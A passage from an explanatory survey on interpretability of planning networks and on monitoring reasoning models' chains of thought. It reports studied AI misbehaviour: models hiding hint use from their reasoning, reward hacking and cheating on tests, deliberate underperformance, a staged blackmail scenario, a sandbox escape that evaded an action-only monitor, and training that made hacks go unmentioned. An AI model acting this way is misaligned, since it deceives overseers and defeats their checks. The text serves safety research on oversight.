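The probes were more complicated than necessary, because many channels store planned moves directly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by inspecting all 96 channels of their copy of the network by hand. If a "box down" channel is active on a square, the network plans to push a box down from there. They labelled 20 channels for box moves, 10 for the agent's moves and 29 that combine directions. Some of these path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, which lets the network plan two pushes in different directions from the same square.

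Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share solved by 41.3%. Editing the agent-move channels directly redirected the agent in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the earlier probe. The probe relied partly on channels that only correlate with the plan.

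Because the channels have clear meanings, the researchers could read part of the planning method from the weights between them. In one test puzzle, a box has two equally good routes to a target: down then right, or right then down. Say the target is two squares below the box and two to its right.

1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets mark the first moves. "Down" and "right" both become active on the box's square. Near the target, "right" becomes active on the square to its left and "down" on the square above it.
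2. Extension kernels lengthen these fragments. One kernel copies "down" from a square to the square below, which extends a path forwards from the box. Another copies it to the square above, which extends a path backwards from the target. Weaker kernels add turns, so the network tends to continue straight until something blocks the way.
3. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops the paths from running on. The fragments from both ends meet, and for a moment both complete routes are active.
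4. On the box's square, "down" and "right" suppress each other until one is left. The extension kernels carry the result along the rest of the route.

The suppression can settle even an exact tie, because the weight with which "down" reinforces itself is slightly larger than the one for "right". A simplified version with invented weights shows how. Suppose both start at 0.5, and at each update

new strength = own weight × own strength − 0.5 × rival's strength

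with an own weight of 1.6 for "down" and 1.5 for "right", and all results kept between 0 and 1.

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The real network had chosen a route by the end of the ticks for the second move. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

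The agent must stand above a box to push it down, so the agent's "down" channel copies the box's plan one square higher. Other channels pick out the planned move on the agent's current square and spread it across the board, where the final network reads it. Editing these channels changed the next move as intended in 99.7% of cases.

The extension kernels can also undo a path. On a larger board, a path growing backwards from the target ran into a wall. The negative activation there spread back along the path and weakened it until an alternative replaced it. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network kept the original path and planned to push the box through the wall.

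### How far this is a search

Classical search needs a representation of states, a model of what each action does, a rule for what to explore next and a way to evaluate the results. The network has a partial version of each. Its representation of states stores moves on squares rather than complete future boards. Its extension kernels encode where a push takes a box, its preference for straight lines guides exploration, and the strength of an activation works somewhat like a value.

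The network matches a planning algorithm least closely in how it values plans. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial routes, one of 13 moves and one of 7, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The network usually takes short routes only because they reach the target first, even though its training reward penalized every move.

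Unlike greedy best-first search, the network also keeps no list of unexplored alternatives, and it offers none of the guarantees of a classical planner. It does have some advantage in speed. A version with nine layers solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller network took ten hours to solve 94%.

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of comparing several plans by their predicted value. They could not find such values with a probe, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones on which A* explored more states. Their later work found competing routes and a mechanism that selects among them, so "search" is a fair description of how the network finds a route. But they found no calculation of what each complete route would earn, so the term poorly describes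 how the network decides that a route is good.

The later paper goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. This matters for safety because the learned goal may differ from the one the trainers rewarded. The missing penalty for path length is a small, harmless example. But the label depends on treating activation strengths as a value function, which they only roughly approximate.

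Much of the behaviour also remains unexplained. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and they do not know what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. A simple regression on the board and the future moves predicted the box channels' activations with a correlation of only about 66%, so even the labelled channels contain information that their labels do not describe.

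### What the understanding cost

This network is tiny compared with DeepSeek-R1, which has about 520,000 times as many parameters. Yet even after several teams had studied it and every channel had been inspected by hand, the resulting account was still partial, according to its authors. The network was also unusually convenient to study because, unlike a language model's activations, each of its activations belongs to a particular square, so researchers can draw a planned move on the board.

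Some of this work does not have to be repeated for each network. Using a simple automatic labelling method, Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. The analysis also gave them a new way to control the network. The copy could follow a zigzag corridor on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on larger ones, because activation faded along the path. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2 extended the limit to 25 squares without retraining, though larger multipliers can make the activations chaotic.

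AI systems may take over more of this interpretability work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of six language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans. They divided the findings of the original study, which Chung had worked on, into 11 parts. Without web access, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of these over three runs. The agents were better at finding information with probes than at using it to change the network's behaviour, and they missed that the network plans from both ends.

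That is impressive for agents working without human help, but they began with a promising question and a network already known to contain an answer. The 2025 paper may also have been in the models' training data. One of the paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond it and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for pursuing minor details.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

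Leela Chess Zero is a more demanding test of these methods. Its transformer plays at grandmaster level even without the search program it normally uses. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied it on tactical puzzles with one clearly best line of play in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Swapping in activations from another position had an unusually large effect on the network's output when the swap was made on squares where later moves in that line would land. Blocking a single attention link between squares also had an outsized effect on the odds of the correct first move.

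This shows that Leela uses information about future moves, but not how it produces that information. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether Leela compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in some puzzles Leela gets wrong, look-ahead still operates but learned preferences override it, so knowing the mechanism may not be enough to predict Leela's play.

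In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the whole Leela network into simpler features and traced how these affect one another. In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a slightly higher probability to a pawn capture. The researchers traced the low probability of the checkmating move to a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, near its king. Removing the feature raised that probability to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board had almost the same effect.

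The method therefore scales well enough to diagnose a particular mistake in a strong player, but it has not yet produced a general account of how Leela chooses moves. The Sokoban kernels work the same way on every square and in every level, whereas Lin and colleagues must construct a new map of influences for each position and move. The two leading moves in a position shared only about 7% of their most important features on average, so explaining one reveals little about the other. Some features have no clear interpretation, and language models were unreliable at labelling features automatically.

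## Reasoning models: deliberation written as text

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Much of their deliberation is in ordinary words, called a chain of thought, whereas researchers had to extract the Sokoban network's plan from its activations. At first, users got a chain of thought by asking a chatbot to "think step by step". In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results from training models to reason this way to mid-2023. According to Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, OpenAI's o1 made such models popular, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and its training recipe about four months later. Each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 offers five or six levels of reasoning effort.

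### Why writing helps

A single pass through GPT-3 runs 96 layers one after another, which limits how many steps can depend on each other. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but doesn't raise this limit, because each layer can only use the output of earlier layers. At the last word, for example, layer 10 can use layer 9's output at earlier positions, but not layer 50's.

Writing a token lengthens the chain of sequential computation. The model chooses the token using the top layer's output, and the token then enters the bottom layer at the next position, so a result that took 96 layers to compute can be the starting point for another 96. However, one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector behind it holds thousands of numbers. Later passes can still use earlier vectors through attention, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom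 layer only as a token.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone keeps swapping two of them. A model can write down the order after each swap:

| Swap | Order written down |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| First and second | B A C D E |
| Second and fifth | B E C D A |
| First and third | C E B D A |

Each new row depends only on the row above and one swap, so the work per row stays the same however long the list is. Without the rows, the model has to combine all the swaps in one pass.

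Theorists have worked out what such steps add for an idealised transformer, which has a fixed number of layers and rounds its numbers to a precision that grows only slowly with the length of the input. In one pass, it can do no more than a circuit with a fixed number of layers of threshold units, like the umbrella unit. On a widely believed conjecture, no such circuit can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps, although a parallel shortcut exists for four cups or fewer. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows how the picture changes with the number of written steps:

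- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the network gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the network can track the cups, and can do anything else that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do in one reading of the input.
- If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, the network can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

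These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In 2024, Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and colleagues provided some practical evidence that it can. They trained small transformers on serial tasks, including shuffles of five objects, and shallow networks did far better with written steps than without.

The limit on a single pass also matters less in practice than the theorem might suggest. A network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This combines a thousand swaps in ten rounds, which a model with 96 layers has room for. The case for writing out steps is stronger on problems with no known shortcut of this kind, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by another number.

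Each token a reasoning model writes requires another pass through the model. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens therefore takes about 740 trillion operations, not counting attention to earlier text.

### How training shapes the text

R1's recipe is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. Each attempt then gets a score:

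advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right attempts a score of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

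This update gives a sentence that solved the problem the same credit as one that didn't help. Useful habits are reinforced more because they appear more often in successful attempts, but harmless filler can persist. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with such rewards, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%, and its chains of thought grew much longer, but they also switched between languages mid-argument. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

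Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't ensure that its reasoning stays readable. Models first learn from human text, so they start with a strong tendency to write reasoning people can follow, but the reward does nothing to maintain that tendency. The post *open weight training practices and implications for cot* notes that even GPT-5 has produced illegible passages, though it concludes that models still mostly reason in a way people can understand.

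### In what sense the text is symbolic

Tokens fit much of Newell and Simon's description of symbols. They are discrete, they combine into larger expressions, and the model creates new expressions that affect its behavior. In an ordinary transformer, the text is also a complete record of the state between tokens, because anyone with the weights and the text so far can recompute every activation and get the same probabilities for the next token. In this respect, a chain of thought resembles Soar's working memory.

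Soar's trace records the rule behind each transition, whereas in a reasoning model billions of learned weights contribute to each token. A reader can see that "B E C D A" became "C E B D A" and check that the step is correct without knowing what computation produced it.

The text a model writes before answering can also help it compute in ways that the words don't show. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on a puzzle about finding three numbers that add up to zero. The networks failed when they had to answer immediately but succeeded after writing a row of dots. The dots carried no readable content and added no serial depth, but each gave the network another position at which to compute in parallel. The result shows that transformers can use filler text this way, but these networks needed special training to do so, and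 the result does not imply that commercial models do it.

### Hints that never reach the page

The best-known test of whether written reasoning is faithful uses hints. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint pointing to one option. The six kinds of hint included a user's remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and what looked like improperly obtained access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers recorded whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint.

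Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. For the more troubling hints, such as the improperly obtained answer, the rates were 20% and 29%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other.

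The study also trained models in six environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full reward. The models learned to give that answer on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

These rates rule out treating a chain of thought as a complete account of how a model reached its answer. They are weaker evidence about hard tasks, because a hint such as "the answer is A" takes almost no work to use. The model can copy it in a single pass, and the text that follows may only make the choice look reasoned. When a task needs more serial steps than one pass allows, some of the work has to appear in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for reading models' reasoning on this necessity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,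 tested hints that took real work to decode and found that the reasoning almost always showed the model working on them.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) weakens this reassurance. It tested whether the text reveals the key factors behind an answer, counting only problems that the model needs the text to solve, and still found failures. This is plausible because a model can need the text to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced it. For example, a model may need to write out the arithmetic for a loan application, while the applicant's name sways a judgement about character that the model can make in one pass, without writing it out.

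A text can also leave something out and remain useful. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. The text isn't strictly faithful to the whole computation, but any reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a particular property of the model's behaviour. The monitor can fail because the information is missing or because it is in a form the monitor can't understand.

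### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the input, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer.
- Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and ask whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
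- Outcome-property evaluations ask whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The score, g-mean², multiplies two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also defines it. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. Imagine 100 coding runs, in 40 of which the model cheated:

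| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged (of 40) | Honest runs flagged (of 60) | Sensitivity × specificity | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good but imperfect | 32 | 6 | 0.80 × 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Flags everything | 40 | 60 | 1.00 × 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flips a coin | 20 | 30 | 0.50 × 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Flags only open confessions | 10 | 0 | 0.25 × 1.00 | 0.25 |

Because g-mean² is the product of the two rates, it is low whenever a monitor does badly on either one, while ordinary accuracy can still be high. If only 5 runs in 100 involved cheating, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate, but its g-mean² would be zero.

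Interventions need more care, because nobody can observe what the model would have done in the same run without the hint. Suppose a model picks option C in 20% of runs without a hint and 60% with one. In 100 runs with the hint, the hint must have caused at least 40 of the 60 C answers, but the model might have given up to 20 of them anyway. A monitor is not wrong to find no trace of the hint in those 20. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that, in general, nobody can identify which answers the hint caused. OpenAI's score therefore uses the attributable share, (60 − 20) ÷ 60, or two-thirds.

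When an intervention has no effect, about half of the measured effects still come out above zero by chance, and the original method kept all of these. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs for each condition to decide whether the effect is real, and calculate the score from the other 12. In one training run, monitorability had appeared to fall late in training on a test of deliberate underperformance. The new method showed that this fall was an artefact. By then, the model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose, so the old score mostly measured how well the monitor detected behaviour that was no longer occurring.

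### Reasoning against actions, and the price of reading it

In almost every setting that OpenAI studied in December 2025, a monitor did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and final outputs alone. Bowen Baker and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had earlier watched a model learn two ways of cheating on coding tasks. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. Giving the monitor more computing time also helped more when it could read the reasoning.

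Monitors that see only a model's actions may be becoming less effective. In a simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and the institute tested a version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

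Making reasoning easier to monitor takes more computation. OpenAI trained models whose training compute differed up to a hundredfold and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A large model with little reasoning and a smaller one with more can reach about the same score on science, mathematics and coding problems. The smaller model is easier to monitor, presumably because it has to do more of its work in the text. But it uses more computation than the large model at low effort, and the large model would score slightly better if it used that extra computation to reason for longer. OpenAI calls this loss a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, and one was noticeably off the trend, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

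Asking questions afterwards takes less compute, because a developer can do it only for suspicious runs. OpenAI kept the original reasoning in the model's input and asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This improved the monitor, especially when the model had reasoned little at first. Most of the gain came from the model's new chain of thought and less from its answer, so a monitor should not rely on what the model tells the user.

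Monitorability also varied by topic. It was very low on Scruples, which tests whether monitors can spot reasoning aimed at pleasing the user. Monitors can therefore score well on average over 24 environments while missing almost all of one kind of misbehaviour.

### Whether a model can control its own reasoning

A monitor would be far less useful if a model could leave incriminating steps out of its reasoning at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, defines chain-of-thought controllability as a model's ability to control properties of its chain of thought in ways that reduce monitorability. Testing this directly would require a model that tries to evade its monitors, so the researchers instead measured the share of chains of thought that comply with an instruction about how to reason.

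*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, introduces CoT-Control, a test of more than 13,000 tasks that pair problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about how the model should write its reasoning. A model might have to write only in lowercase, or reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Thirteen models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, though they were much better at controlling their final answers. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so misunderstanding wasn't the cause.

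Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut control by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them slightly increased their control.

Those figures quickly became dated. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (October 2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't yet exist. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models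 leave content out without being told to.

OpenAI has changed its assessment too. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. This seems to conflict with the OLMo result, but the OLMo training covered only mathematics, and different kinds of reinforcement learning need not have the same effect. The study also found that stronger base models can solve more problems without writing anything, and concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra already scores lower than earlier OpenAI models on the standard tests.

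Controllability is an imperfect guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depends on both the instruction and the evaluation. For example, leaving out a topic might hide something from a monitor, but writing in lowercase would not. A model could also have excellent control and never use it to evade a monitor. A rise in the controllability score is therefore better treated as an early warning than as a measurement of how much oversight has been lost.

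### Editing a written step

A developer who runs an open model can stop it partway through its reasoning, change a sentence and let it continue. This requires no special tools, so it is the easiest form of steering in any neural system covered so far. Editing the text also tests whether the model's answer depends on it. If someone changes the third row of the cup table from "B E C D A" to "E B C D A", a model that relies on its text should finish with "C B E D A".

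In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it or replaced it with dots. Cutting it short or inserting mistakes often changed the answers to algebra word problems but rarely changed the answers to easy science questions, which suggests that the model had settled on the science answers before writing its explanations. Rewording the reasoning did not reduce accuracy and dots did not improve it, so the gains came from what the text said and not from its exact wording or its length alone.

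If the answer stays the same after a reasoning step is altered, the step may have had no effect on the answer, or the model may have detected and corrected the mistake. Reasoning models often check their work, so a model that corrects errors and one whose text doesn't affect its answer can respond to an edit in the same way. The Sokoban network similarly returned to its own plan after researchers stopped editing.

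Another weakness of hand-written edits is that they add words the model would rarely have written. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Uzay Macar, Paul Bogdan and colleagues instead had the model continue from the same point many times, then compared the continuations that contained a given kind of statement with those that did not. Statements produced this way changed decisions more strongly and consistently than sentences inserted by hand. The researchers also tested a staged scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Statements about self-preservation had unusually little effect on the decision, even though they look like the obvious motive. Deleting all of them would have made the text less alarming but left the behaviour largely unchanged.

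Editing a reasoning model's text gives less control than editing a Soar rule. The change is easy to make and read, but its effect is probabilistic, and the model may undo it a few sentences later.

### What happens when training penalises the text

It is tempting to train a model out of bad reasoning by penalising it. Google did this by accident and described the result in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly, also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng quotes the figures:

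| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who watched only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved while it was getting worse. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the signs of hacking, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but Baker and colleagues found the same pattern when they penalised a model's reasoning on purpose.

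Some accidents of this kind have no visible effects. OpenAI also discovered that it had graded some models' reasoning during training, and after investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have done substantial harm to monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. How much damage such grading does probably depends on how strong the pressure is, how long it lasts and how often it punishes something the model would otherwise have written.

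Hiding the reasoning from the grader isn't a complete solution either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways penalties on the final output can still change the reasoning before it. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. And because later tokens depend on earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both, just as it made every token in a successful attempt more likely in the example of eight attempts above. The paper's two countermeasures gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

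### Rewarding informative reasoning

Training pressure could also work in the monitor's favour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a model cheats in half of its runs. Before reading anything, a monitor faces one full bit of uncertainty about each run. If the reasoning mentions the cheating in 80% of the cases where it happens, and never otherwise, then 40% of all runs contain a mention and the monitor can be certain about them. In the other 60%, the chance of cheating is still one in six, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The text therefore supplies

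1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61 bits

Reading a model's reasoning text can help a monitor only if the text contains information about the behavior being monitored. Even then, Anwar and colleagues identify two ways a real monitor can fall short. An information gap arises when the monitor can't extract what the text contains, for instance because the model reasons in a private code. Elicitation error arises when the monitor has the information but applies the wrong test, for instance because its instructions describe cheating too narrowly.

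The paper then proposes two training methods. One rewards the model when a monitor correctly identifies the property of interest from the model's reasoning, which requires examples with known answers. The other rewards reasoning that carries more information about the output and doesn't require known answers. Both methods improved the monitor's accuracy in several environments, and the reasoning did not degenerate even though the model was trained against a monitor.

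Google accidentally penalized honest mentions of shortcuts, while these methods reward them. But the first method covers only the properties that someone has thought to label. The second relies on mutual information, which can be high even when people can't read the text. A private code that perfectly predicted every output would maximize it, so the second method still needs something else to keep the reasoning in plain language.

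## Claude's unspoken reasoning, read and edited in its activations

A language model can work through a short chain of inference without writing any of it down. Researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, first traced such steps with attribution graphs, which show how features inside a network influence one another on the way to a particular output. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues published the best-known examples in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active, followed by features that promote the word "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model also chose rhymes in advance. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it began the next line.

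Each graph explained one output, and the researchers found the explanation satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In July 2026 the same group described a simpler tool, which lists the words a model is disposed to say at each point in its computation, even if it never says them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used the tool to read and edit intermediate steps, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

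### The Jacobian lens

A model turns its last layer's vector into token scores by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, W_U. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers. This works fairly well near the end of the network, but layers further back represent information differently, so their readings are often gibberish. The Jacobian lens translates the earlier vector into the final layer's terms before applying W_U.

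To find the translation, imagine changing the vector h at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at that position and at every later position t′. For a small enough change, the shift is proportional to it. The Jacobian matrix records how far each number in the final vector moves for each unit of change in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text and over pairs of positions:

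J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions, with t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer. To read a vector, the lens multiplies it by that layer's matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps, where "norm" is a rescaling:

word scores = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

The averaging separates what a direction generally stands for from what it happens to lead to in one context. Suppose a small push in one direction changes the scores of two words as follows (the numbers are invented):

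| Context | Change for "spider" | Change for "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about legs | 1 | 4 |
| A story set in a garden | 3 | 0 |
| A film review | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The average correctly identifies the direction as "spider", which the model can turn into "eight" when a question requires it. The direction would seem to mean "eight" if we looked only at the question about legs.

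Counting effects on later positions also matters, because a model may look up a concept before it is needed. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. On reading "Michael Jordan", a model looks up "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda also explains why the lens does better than the tuned lens, which uses regression to predict the final output from an earlier layer. Regression picks up whatever usually follows from a concept, so the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. The lens avoids this because it measures the effect of a tiny push, which is too small to set off those further inferences.

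The lens assigns one direction in activation space to each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions could reproduce almost any vector in countless ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space at each layer as the set of vectors that are sums of only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, adding more token directions beyond that number typically improved the match to a real activation no more than adding random ones. The J-space consists of patterns across ordinary units and has no neurons of its own.

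The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, cautions that this does not mean J-space holds a tenth of the dimensions or a tenth of the information. Readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Recognisable concepts appear from about 38% of the way through, and after about 92% the readings mostly show the next token.

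### Swapping one concept for another

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, the researchers swapped how strongly the activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else. The answer changed to "6". On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

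Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6", which is good evidence for two separate steps. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", so that the first swap edited the answer directly, both swaps should have worked in the same layers. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths of Opus 4.5.

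Planned words also affect the words before them. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" from the start of the line. Swapping "fight" for "light" in the activations changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The Sokoban network's arrows similarly showed moves the agent had not yet made.

The lens is designed to find directions that affect a model's output, so editing those directions would be expected to change the output. To test whether editing the rest of the activation would work just as well, the researchers built concept vectors without using the lens and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. They swapped each part separately in two tests. In one, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered two-step questions.

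| Part swapped | Chosen item: target among the five likeliest words | Two-step question: target answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the first test and typically 10–15% in the second. Even the remainder seemed to work largely by recreating the concept in the J-space in later layers. Blocking this reduced the remainder's success rate to zero in the first test and 6% in the second.

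The model can also use one stored concept for several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, mostly because the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the words for them.

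### Holding a thought, and doing without one

The model can put a concept into its J-space when instructed to. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Midway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first in several layers. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". The copied text mentioned neither fruit nor arithmetic.

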